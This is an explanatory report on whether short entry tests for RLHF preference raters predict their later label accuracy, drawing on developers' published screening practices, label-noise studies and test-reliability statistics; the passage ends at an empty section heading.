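# Do entry tests for preference raters predict the quality of their labels?

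## What entry tests for preference raters are meant to predict

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to compare the models' answers. A rater reads a request and two answers, then records which answer is better. That record is a preference label. It is one kind of oversight data, meaning any human judgement of AI outputs that developers use to train, correct or evaluate a system. Developers and the platforms that supply their raters often require applicants to pass a short, one-time entry test before giving them paid rating work. A company that relies on this test assumes that a small sample of someone's judgement on one day is a fair guide to thousands of later judgements, which may be spread over months.

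### How a label reaches the model

The usual way to train on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate program that takes a request and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Last, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels.

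The bridge from labels to numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen when the two scores are equal, and an 88% chance when its score is two points higher. Training raises the score of whichever answer the rater chose and lowers the score of the other, until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. A mistaken label therefore raises the score of the worse answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. Since it may well be wrong even when the label is correct, the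 developer cannot catch mistaken labels just by looking for faults in the chosen answers.

When few people label a preference dataset, one rater's mistakes can make up a fair share of it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

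The harm that label errors do depends on how many there are and where they fall. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs of a public preference dataset, then trained reward models on the data. With 10% of pairs swapped, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little, in Wu's view, to trigger a quality audit. With 50% swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, but the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for moderate noise. When a quarter of the training labels were replaced with random ones, a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804.

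Scattered labelling errors partly cancel out, unlike errors on close calls. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in quality, as scored by the reward model, almost none of the signal remained. Swapping the same number of clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels and that the later training of the language model amplifies these errors. Their automatic error detector flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in five public datasets. The flagged labels are only possible errors, because a detector of this kind cannot easily distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

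A developer cannot trace a model's bad behaviour back to a particular rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that training data for language models mixes labels from many sources, human and AI, so the finished model's performance does not show how well any one person worked. The developer therefore has to judge the rater directly. One way is to mix check items, which are tasks with a known answer, unmarked into the ordinary work. An entry test judges the rater earlier, before the company has paid for any labels.

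### What applicants have to do

In the entry test closest to the job, applicants judge a few sample comparisons, and the company scores their choices against its own researchers' answers. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested applicants at Meta on ten pairs, set the pass mark just above 85%, and also read the applicants' written reasons. They accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants.

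Tests of reading and writing are less like the rating work itself. Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants and AI raters, checks whether candidates follow instructions, think logically and attend to detail. According to Prolific's *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand*, they then take a final assessment in which they rank model outputs, spot factual errors and write structured responses. Raters need to read carefully to compare two long answers, but that may not be enough, and writing a good answer is a somewhat different skill from recognising one.

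For specialist material, some tests measure subject knowledge. A rater who cannot follow a proof or a piece of code may prefer the answer that sounds more confident. Prolific has a related category, called comparative reasoning, for people who can find subtle errors in multi-step processes, and admits them through a separate skill assessment.

Other firms interview applicants. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that an AI interviews applicants to Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI systems, and adapts its questions to their field. Staff then review the interview. Successful applicants grade AI work, such as a financial memo or a legal brief, against detailed rubrics. Talking knowledgeably about banking surely draws on some of the same knowledge as grading banking memos, but applying a rubric to the fortieth memo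 of the week takes more patience.

Many platforms also record workers' past approvals, and clients can filter workers by that record. Li and colleagues considered only workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. An approval rate reflects months of real work, unlike a ten-item test, but it measures how often clients accepted the work, and they accept a lot of work without checking it. Li and colleagues at first also required the platform's "Master" badge, but dropped this requirement when badge holders turned out to cost more without doing significantly better work.

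### A worked example

Suppose an applicant labels ten pairs and matches the answer key on nine, the lowest passing score under Li and colleagues' rule. The company hires her, and she labels 5,000 pairs over the next three months.

The company wanted the entry test to predict how good those 5,000 labels would be. In testing, the later performance that a test is meant to predict is called the criterion. To measure it, the company could draw 500 of her pairs at random, have experts decide which answer in each pair is better, and count how many of her labels match. If 390 match, her label accuracy, the share of her labels that match a reference answer held to be correct, is 78%, and about 1,100 of her 5,000 labels are probably wrong. If she had kept up the 90% accuracy of her entry test, about 500 would be wrong.

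She may not have got worse. Someone who is right 78% of the time will, by luck, score nine or ten on roughly one ten-pair test in three, and with ten different pairs she might have scored seven and failed. The test lacks reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people rather than chance. A test with low reliability cannot predict much, even if its questions are sensible.

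The test pairs may also have differed from those raters see in ordinary work. Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which all four of their researchers had agreed, then removed the obvious ones. This makes the answer key fair, but it excludes the close calls, which occur in ordinary work and did the most damage when Wu corrupted them.

To find out whether the test predicts accuracy, the company needs an entry score and a later accuracy figure for many raters, not just one. The correlation between the scores and the accuracy figures is the test's predictive validity. A correlation of 1 means that later accuracy rises exactly in step with the entry score, while a correlation of 0 means that the score doesn't help distinguish better raters from worse ones.

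A company may have no expert answers for the later work, so it may measure agreement instead, which is the share of items that two raters, or a rater and a researcher, label the same way, whether or not they are right. If our rater and a colleague both tend to pick the longer answer, they will often agree even when they are wrong. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2023) found something similar among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers who passed a two-step screening agreed strongly with one another about the quality of text summaries, but they matched expert judgements less well than the researchers had expected. Nine out of ten on the entry test is, strictly, also a measure of agreement. It measures accuracy only if the researchers' answers are right, and Coyne observes that a developer who scores raters this way is treating them as stand-ins for the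 designers' own judgement.

### Better, ranked, and for how long

"Does the test work?" can mean several things, and a yes to one of them does not carry over to the rest.

Predicting label quality can mean that accepted raters are more accurate, on average, than the rejected applicants would have been. This is hard to check because companies never see labels from the applicants they reject. Ouyang and colleagues came closest by hiring a second group from the same vendors without any screening. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, which gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent. This is weak evidence either way, because the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and some of the unscreened raters would presumably have passed. Who is in the pool certainly matters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri,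 Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But they identified those annotators from their labels, so the result doesn't show whether an entry test would have found them.

Whether the test also ranks the people who pass is a separate question. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a qualification test, and the 145 who passed then marked the names of diseases in medical abstracts. Their average F-score, which combines the share of disease names a worker found with the share of the worker's marks that were correct, was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.130. Among workers who did more than ten abstracts, the standard deviation was 0.078. Much of the spread therefore came from people who had done too few abstracts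 to measure properly, but differences remained among workers who had passed the same test.

To tell such people apart, a company would need entry scores that differ by more than chance would explain. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of research on securing AI systems that look up documents, gave its 32 trained annotators a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. Everyone passed, with scores between 95% and 98%, a spread that chance could easily produce. A test like that may confirm that everybody understood the instructions, but it would be nearly useless for deciding who should get the difficult cases.

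Raters' work may also change over time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) tracked crowdworkers who had each completed more than 100 tasks, such as describing images and answering questions about them, and found that their accuracy changed very little over the whole time they worked. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then repeated some of the labelling after a long stretch of work. Their earlier and later labels matched only moderately, with an average score of 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Both findings can be true, because the influence task depends far more on judgement, a person can change many answers while staying about as accurate overall, and some of the changes may have been improvements.

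An entry test keeps predicting accuracy only if the gap between high and low scorers lasts. Even perfectly steady accuracy among working raters would not show that the gap has lasted. If low scorers catch up with practice while high scorers stay where they were, the entry score stops predicting accuracy, though nobody has got worse.

### The missing study

No published study follows preference raters from an entry test to the accuracy of their labels weeks or months later. A company could run one with ordinary methods: it would admit some applicants who scored below the pass mark, keep everyone's scores, and have experts re-judge a random sample of each person's labels at intervals.

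The main obstacle is that those who hold the records do not publish them. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. OpenAI described its screening for InstructGPT, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information on screening for GPT-4 or later work. Developers may not have long-term records of individual raters themselves. Lambert writes that a typical data contract might run for six weeks, so vendors probably hold the longer histories, if anyone keeps them.

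We have to rely on other evidence instead, and the evidence closest to the task of preference rating tends to be the weakest at linking entry scores to later labels. Developers' own reports cover people doing this task, but they describe the entry test and seldom how those who passed it performed afterward. Analyses of preference data show how often competent raters disagree, and therefore how much accuracy a test could predict, but they usually lack entry scores to compare with the labels.

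Crowdworkers work under much the same conditions as preference raters (remote piecework after a short qualification test), and some of the records cover the same workers for long periods, but most of their tasks have clearer right answers than a choice between two decent replies. Professional essay scorers and classroom observers judge quality in a way more like preference raters do, and their employers re-test them, but they have far more training and supervision.

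Research on hiring is the furthest from preference rating in subject matter, but psychologists in that field have repeatedly correlated scores on tests taken before a job with performance on it, in some cases years later. Nobody has published such a study of preference raters. The hiring studies often measure performance by a supervisor's opinion, which is very different from a count of correct labels. Statistical theory involves no raters, but the limits it sets on what ten items can reveal about anyone also apply to preference raters.

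## How AI developers have screened raters

Between 2019 and 2023, several AI developers published enough detail to reconstruct how they hired raters. Each account is a case report covering what one team required of applicants and, sometimes, how often the raters it hired agreed with the researchers. No team set out to learn whether its screening worked. Teams building similar systems tested applicants for quite different things, and the most careful measurement tended to come after hiring.

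### OpenAI's paid trials

An early OpenAI project left quality control largely to Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. Scale's labelers picked the best of four pieces of text, so they would have matched the researchers 25% of the time by guessing. They matched on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. Ziegler and colleagues remark that such low agreement complicated Scale's quality control. Disagreement with the researchers is a poor way to identify careless labelers if careful ones also disagree with them more often than not.

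A year later, OpenAI took much of this work in-house. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, then trained them for pay. The trainees compared summaries from a shared set, and for some pairs they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, but published neither threshold. Because trainees got feedback as they went, this screen partly measured how quickly they learned the researchers' standards, which a test without feedback cannot do.

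The researchers kept measuring labelers after the real work began. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers with one another. The researchers also occasionally labeled pairs themselves to check each person against their own judgment. They calculated how confident each labeler had to be, on a nine-point scale, for that person's choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They kept good labelers for the life of the project and fired the worst.

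Labelers' agreement with the researchers still ranged from about 65% (the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons) to about 85% (the most proficient on the easiest). Most of that spread probably comes from the difficulty of the comparisons rather than the proficiency of the labelers, because the researchers' agreement with one another also ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest.

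Stiennon and colleagues then tried leaving out the workers with poorer agreement rates, and the reward model did not improve. This is the closest any result in these reports comes to testing the benefit of stricter selection. It is weak evidence about the effect of removing screening altogether, because the workers had all cleared the training period and dropping some of them also shrank the dataset. But it does suggest that, past a certain point, keeping a mediocre labeler's work is better than discarding it. Extra labels had a clearer benefit, as taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected just one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

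OpenAI used a similar trial for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web. Prospective contractors did a few hours of paid work, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves, gave the same tasks to every labeler, and monitored agreement. Final agreement was 74% between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. The busiest five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so misjudging just two of them during screening could do considerable damage to the dataset.

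For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), some of OpenAI's quality control used written feedback rather than scores. A second labeler often commented in detail on a finished task, and the first labeler could reply.

### Tests scored against the researchers' answers

Other teams relied more on a formal test. The InstructGPT team and Li and colleagues at Meta compared applicants' choices with their own. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Llama 2*, which describes a family of Meta's chat models. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also did this in *Safe RLHF*, a Peking University project on making a model both helpful and harmless.

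| Team | What applicants did | Length | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive requests, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge | Not given | About 75% agreement on flagging and ranking; 6 out of 7 for the written replies |
| Touvron and colleagues | Took four tests, including one of language skills and one of grading and ranking answers | 50 minutes for the language test; 42 and 31 questions in two others | 80% agreement on the 42 questions |
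| Li and colleagues | Chose between two answers and explained each choice | 10 pairs | Above 85% agreement, with coherent reasons |
| Dai and colleagues | Showed proficiency in English and answered questions with a key | Not given | 90% accuracy |

Pass marks are a poor guide to how selective a team was unless the reader also knows how hard the questions were and who took the test. Dai and colleagues set the highest mark in the table and kept 70 of about 200 candidates, or 35%. Li and colleagues set a slightly lower mark but kept only 2.9%. Li's questions may have been harder, since the team had removed the obvious pairs, or the applicants may have differed. Dai's candidates came from a local annotation firm that already knew them from earlier projects, while Li's came from an open marketplace.

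Scoring rules also affect who passes. Li and colleagues let applicants answer that neither response was significantly better, and gave half a point for that answer. Although the researchers thought all ten pairs had a clear winner, an applicant could decline to choose on two, get the other eight right, and pass with nine points.

Ouyang and colleagues used soft cutoffs and made the final choice of raters subjectively, from anonymised results. They wanted people who would notice potentially harmful text and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Ranking answers was only one of their four criteria, although the reward model would learn from rankings. Someone who ranked answers very well could still be rejected for a clumsy reply to a sensitive request.

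After the test, Li and colleagues emailed their 29 raters about fair pay and any problems, but they describe no further checks of accuracy. The stakes were lower in their study because the raters compared finished models and produced no training data. The InstructGPT labelers, by contrast, received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room.

The *Safe RLHF* team continued to check annotators' work batch by batch. The firm's own quality team reviewed each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. Dai and colleagues write that demanding perfect agreement would have been unrealistic and expensive, and might have introduced the researchers' own biases into the data.

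That 90% is much higher than the 73% rate at which researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other on one set of comparisons. Part of the explanation may be that Dai's annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and those labels are often more clear-cut than a preference. It may also be easier to agree with a label already on the screen than to arrive at the same one independently. The 90% comes from a batch review and the 73% from a blind comparison, so they measure different things and don't show that Dai's annotators were the better judges.

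### Anthropic's choice of good writers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened raters by their writing rather than by a test of labelling. They suspected that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well, and writing was quicker to check.

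Their workers chatted with the model and, at each turn, chose the better of two replies. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and these were all US-based and held the "Master" badge that Li and colleagues later found to be poor value. The researchers read conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, to judge how sophisticated and varied they were. They put the workers who impressed them on a list of people to keep. The team hired others through Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

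Afterwards, the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves. They agreed with the workers 63% of the time on average, which they called poor; guessing would give 50%. This does not prove that good writers make bad judges, because the team had no group of weak writers to compare them with, had told workers to use their own idea of helpfulness, and suspected that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative. But the team had an impression of each leading worker's writing and many of that worker's labels, so they could have checked whether the best writers among them were also the best judges. They published only the average agreement.

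Individual workers agreed only weakly with the researchers, but the largest reward model trained on their labels agreed slightly more often, presumably because many of the workers' mistakes cancelled out. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, however, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links because few of them checked facts. A spot-check of someone's writing would be unlikely to catch that habit, but an entry test could check for it with a pair in which the more impressive reply has a dead link.

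The work also changed late in the project, when the team replaced the models that workers were judging about once a week for about five weeks. A reward model trained on all the data predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the earliest models, 70% for an intermediate set and 67% for the latest. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. An entry test built from the first model's replies would therefore have become less like the job over time.

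### Screened and unscreened raters at OpenAI

None of these teams compared the raters it chose with the people it turned away. The closest comparison available is with the unscreened group that Ouyang and colleagues hired, whose members agreed with one another more often (77.3 ± 1.3%) than the screened raters did (72.6 ± 1.5%). The difference is hard to attribute entirely to chance, but it doesn't show that the screened raters were worse.

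Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

On these assumptions, 72.6% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and 77.3% to about 87%. If the unscreened raters were right only 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two of them would both be wrong on 4% of pairs and would agree on 68%. If they were still right 80% of the time but tended to make the same mistakes, they might both be wrong on 9% of pairs. They would then agree on 78%, more often than the more accurate group.

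The screening may itself have lowered agreement. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content across many topics and cultures, and they asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. People chosen for their range might well disagree more than people hired without regard to it, in which case the lower figure would be a result of the screening working as intended.

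The two groups also did different work. Only the screened labelers produced training data, while the unscreened ones helped evaluate the finished models. The two agreement figures may therefore rest on different comparisons, and agreement depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Among the researchers on the summarisation project, agreement differed by 15 points between the hardest pairs and the easiest, about three times the gap between the InstructGPT groups.

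None of this shows that the test works either, because we don't know how accurate each group was. Both screened and unscreened raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, so an untested group may be good enough if a developer only wants to know which of two very different models is better. The comparison doesn't show whether untested raters would do as well at the harder job of choosing between two decent answers from the same model.

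### How often researchers mention screening

Most research that depends on human judgement gives less detail than these reports. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on natural language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. The papers mentioned screening crowdworkers for 24% of the tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 18% of those from 2022 to 2025.

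The fall is misleading because this figure counts only the screening of crowdworkers, and the share of tasks using them dropped from 47% to 25%. As a share of crowdsourced tasks, mentions of screening rose from about half to about 70%, though this is approximate because some tasks mixed crowdworkers with other annotators. Researchers who still hire from a crowd seem to have become more careful about screening, or at least more likely to report it.

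Fewer of these papers probably used an actual entry test. The audit counts a minimum approval rate as screening, so it groups teams that only set that filter on Mechanical Turk with teams that wrote and marked an exam. The rates may also be too high because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation. On the other hand, some teams surely screened people without reporting it.

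Preference judgements made up about 14% of the tasks in the later period. Researchers often collect them to evaluate a model, and the audit found that evaluation studies described their annotators and quality control less fully than papers that built a dataset. That is unfortunate, because the claim that one model beats another may rest entirely on those annotators.

Haber and colleagues (2023) hired 14 people through Upwork to label online comments as attacks or not. They reported the annotators' ages, languages and nationalities, and said they had screened everyone with example questions and then trained them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce passages from this work as an example of comprehensive reporting, but the passages don't give the pass mark or the number of applicants who failed. The three annotators assigned to each comment were unanimous on only 49.4% of comments. A reader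 can't tell whether a stricter test would have raised that figure or whether the comments were simply hard to judge.

### Recruitment since 2023

For the newest models, most of the evidence about recruitment comes from academic papers and the companies that supply raters. In the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited, the share of tasks done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19% in the earlier period to 37% in the later one. Commercial recruiters also seem to look for specialists. Mercor uses AI to interview candidates, and Prolific has a separate assessment for multi-step reasoning.

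Companies that hire specialists can screen them partly by degree or work history before giving any test. But experienced professionals may be more inclined than crowdworkers to trust their own standards over the client's, so these companies still have a reason to test them on the rating task itself.

AI models have taken over some of the judging. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their model's answers with another model's on 805 test requests, and found that their human raters' preferences on a different set of requests were roughly consistent with GPT-4's results. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a model for nearly all of their labelling. They tested six models on 72 annotation tasks that people had already coded, then used the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the data for the whole audit. Its answers matched the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators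 had matched each other 79.2% of the time.

This was effectively an entry test, and the researchers published every candidate's score, including those of the five models they rejected. However, the test covered facts stated in papers, which are easier to check than preferences. Neither example shows how far AI feedback has replaced human labels in training commercial chatbots, and little public information is available on this.

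### What the developers left out

Several of these teams had the data to study whether their screening predicted later label quality. Dai and colleagues had test results for about 200 candidates and agreement figures from successive batches of work by the 70 they kept. Stiennon and colleagues knew how often each labeler had agreed with them in training and could see how that labeler later did on the shared comparisons. Either team could have checked whether the first set of figures predicted the second, but neither published such a comparison. Li and colleagues charted the distribution of their applicants' test scores but did not connect the scores to later work.

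A single correlation of this kind would not have settled whether entry tests predict label quality. If Dai's team had found a correlation of 0.3 among 70 annotators, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 0.07 to 0.50, a range that includes both a nearly useless test and a very good one. With Li's 29 raters, the same correlation would have been compatible with no relationship at all. A firm conclusion would have required published figures from several developers.

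The lack of labels from rejected applicants is a bigger gap. OpenAI could have filled part of it by giving the test to its second group of InstructGPT raters, hiring them regardless of their scores, and checking whether the low scorers did worse work. It already had the test and was already paying this group for labels.

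## What a short test can measure, and how selection hides its value

If Dai's or Stiennon's team had correlated its raters' entry test results with the quality of their later work, the correlation would probably have been low even if the test was good. Luck has a large effect on a score based on ten answers, so a short test measures accuracy only roughly. A company can also compare only the people who did well on its test, which lowers the correlation further. Both effects follow from ordinary statistics, so we can estimate their size without any data on raters.

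### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a rater would label 75% of all possible pairs correctly. This share is her true accuracy, p. If she labels n pairs, her score will have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) On ten pairs, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, so she could easily get from six to nine right.

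The formula for reliability weighs this luck against the real differences between applicants:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + e/n)

Here σ² is the variance of true accuracy between raters, e is the average of p(1 − p) across raters, and n is the number of pairs. John Adams explains the formula in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, a 2009 tutorial for RAND, an American research organisation. He applies it to doctors whom insurers score on pass-or-fail checks of patient care, but the arithmetic is the same for raters.

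Suppose applicants have an average true accuracy of 75%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Nobody has published these figures for preference raters, but the assumed standard deviation is not far from the 0.078 in F-scores among the more active workers who marked disease names. Then σ² is 0.06², or 0.0036, and e is about 0.184. On a test of ten pairs, luck adds 0.0184 to the variance, about five times as much as real differences do. Reliability is therefore 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0184), or 0.16.

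| Pairs in the test | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 460 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column, the square root of the reliability, gives the correlation between test scores and true accuracy, because Adams defines reliability as the squared correlation between a measurement and the true value. If the same applicants took two different ten-pair tests, their scores would correlate at only 0.16, because luck affects both scores. True accuracy contains no luck, so a ten-pair score correlates with it more strongly, at 0.40. The score's correlation with later labelling accuracy cannot exceed 0.40 unless luck on the test day carries over into the job.

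A company would see an even lower correlation, because it has to estimate later accuracy from a sample too. It could expect a correlation of at most 0.39 if experts re-judged 500 of each rater's labels, and at most 0.28 if they re-judged only 50. Both figures assume that the test pairs resemble the pairs raters judge on the job and that no rater's true accuracy changes after the test.

According to RAND's tutorial, a common rule of thumb is that reliability should be 0.90 for conclusions about individuals and 0.70 to 0.80 for conclusions about groups. In this example, a test would need about 460 pairs to reach 0.90. At three minutes a pair, that is 23 hours of work. No applicant will do that for free, and few companies will pay for it. Reaching 0.70 to 0.80 would take between 120 and 200 pairs.

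Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 6, the same ten pairs would have a reliability of 0.45. Applicants in an open marketplace may well vary that much, since some are careless and others are excellent. Dai's team recruited from a firm that already knew its annotators, so the same test would probably have been less informative there. In either setting, questions that everyone gets right make the test longer without distinguishing between applicants.

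### Who passes with nine out of ten

Reliability describes a test's scores in general, but a company usually cares about who passes. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, an applicant with true accuracy p passes with probability

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

An applicant who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance rises to 24% for one who is right 75% of the time and to 74% for one who is right 90% of the time. The test therefore keeps out most weak raters, but it also rejects about a quarter of the excellent ones.

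An applicant who guesses between two answers on each of ten questions has a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, so about 11 of 1,000 such applicants would pass. That is a lot compared with the 29 people Li and colleagues accepted from 1,000 applicants, although their check of applicants' written reasons would have caught many of the guessers.

In the example pool, about 27% of applicants pass. To predict an applicant's accuracy, the company should take the difference between the applicant's score and the pool's average, multiply it by the test's reliability, and add the result to the average. For a score of 90%, that gives 75 + 0.16 × (90 − 75), or about 77.5%. This is almost exactly how accurate the hypothetical rater in the first section turned out to be, at 78% after scoring nine on the test. Her employer was disappointed only because it expected her to be 90% accurate.

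Adams calculated how often this kind of selection puts people in the wrong group. He assumed that an insurer wants to identify the best quarter of its doctors and picks the quarter with the highest scores. The insurer misses 57% of the doctors who belong in the top quarter at a reliability of 0.15, 39% at 0.50 and 16% at 0.90. Because it picks as many doctors as belong in the top quarter, the same percentages of the doctors it picks don't belong there.

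A test with low reliability can still lead to good pass/fail decisions. Schauber and Homer (2025), in *Challenging the norm*, imagine a course so well taught that every student finishes comfortably above the pass mark. Their scores would hardly differ, so reliability could fall close to zero, yet every student would deserve to pass. The same may be true of the 32 annotators who all scored between 95% and 98% on their qualification test.

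Schauber and Homer then resampled results from 15 sittings of medical exams at the University of Oslo. Exams needed around 100 questions to meet the usual standards of reliability. But when 5% of students or fewer failed, 50 questions were enough to classify 95% of all students correctly, though passing everyone would have been about as accurate. Still, a company should decide what it wants from a test before choosing its length. A test of ten pairs can keep out most people who guess, but it is far too short to rank good raters.

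### What retakes do

If an applicant has the same chance q of passing on every attempt and the platform allows up to N attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^N (Bertola, 2024, *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams*). The table applies this formula to the pass mark of nine out of ten, with new pairs on each attempt. The last column shows the chance of passing a single test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 18.

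| True accuracy | One attempt | Up to two | Up to three | One 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 9% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 24% | 43% | 57% | 9% |
| 90% | 74% | 93% | 98% | 68% |

The excellent rater is three times as likely to pass as the average one if each gets one attempt, but only 1.7 times as likely if each gets three. She is more than seven times as likely as the average rater to pass the 20-pair test, which uses no more pairs than two attempts at the shorter one. The longer test separates them better because bad luck in one half can cancel good luck in the other. With retakes, as Bertola points out, an applicant who passes by luck doesn't take another attempt that might have shown it was luck.

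Retakes also change how people prepare. In Bertola's model, students who can study between attempts do best to try early with little preparation, since some will pass by luck. For raters, preparation mostly means reading long guidelines, and an applicant with three free attempts has a good reason to skim them the first time.

The table assumes that applicants don't improve, which is unrealistic if a platform reuses its questions. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for police jobs, some of whom took the same tests again in later years. Retakers' scores rose from the first attempt to the second and again from the second to the third. On a ten-pair test, remembering two of the pairs could raise an applicant's score from seven to nine.

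The evidence is less clear on whether people who needed several attempts do worse afterwards. *Retest effects in operational selection settings* (Lievens, Buyse and Sackett, 2005) found that students who passed on their first attempt went on to perform better academically than students who got the same score on their second. This would make sense if some of the second group had been lucky or had merely learned the test. But among the 1,515 police candidates who were eventually hired, those who had needed more attempts did better in training and were less likely to leave. Hausknecht and colleagues had predicted this because they thought persistent applicants would be more motivated. However, police candidates had to wait about a year between attempts, so trying again took much more persistence than clicking "try again" on a rating platform.

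### Why the correlation shrinks after hiring

If an entry test has some value, a chart of applicants' later accuracy against their entry scores shows a wide oval of dots that slopes gently upwards. Removing the applicants below the pass mark leaves a narrow strip almost as tall as the oval. The slope is still there, but it is hard to see among the scatter over such a short range of scores.

Selecting raters by test score lowers the correlation between their scores and their later accuracy, an effect called range restriction. The correlation depends on how much of the variation in accuracy goes with variation in the score, and selection removes most of the variation in the score. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 people whose test scores and job performance correlated at 0.60. When they kept only the top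 half by test score, the correlation dropped to 0.40, although the line that best predicts performance from the score did not change.

The same thing happens with real test scores. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data on several hundred people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admissions tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66 in the full sample but at only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT. Someone who looked only at students at a selective college would think the two tests were much less related than they are.

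### The correction for direct selection

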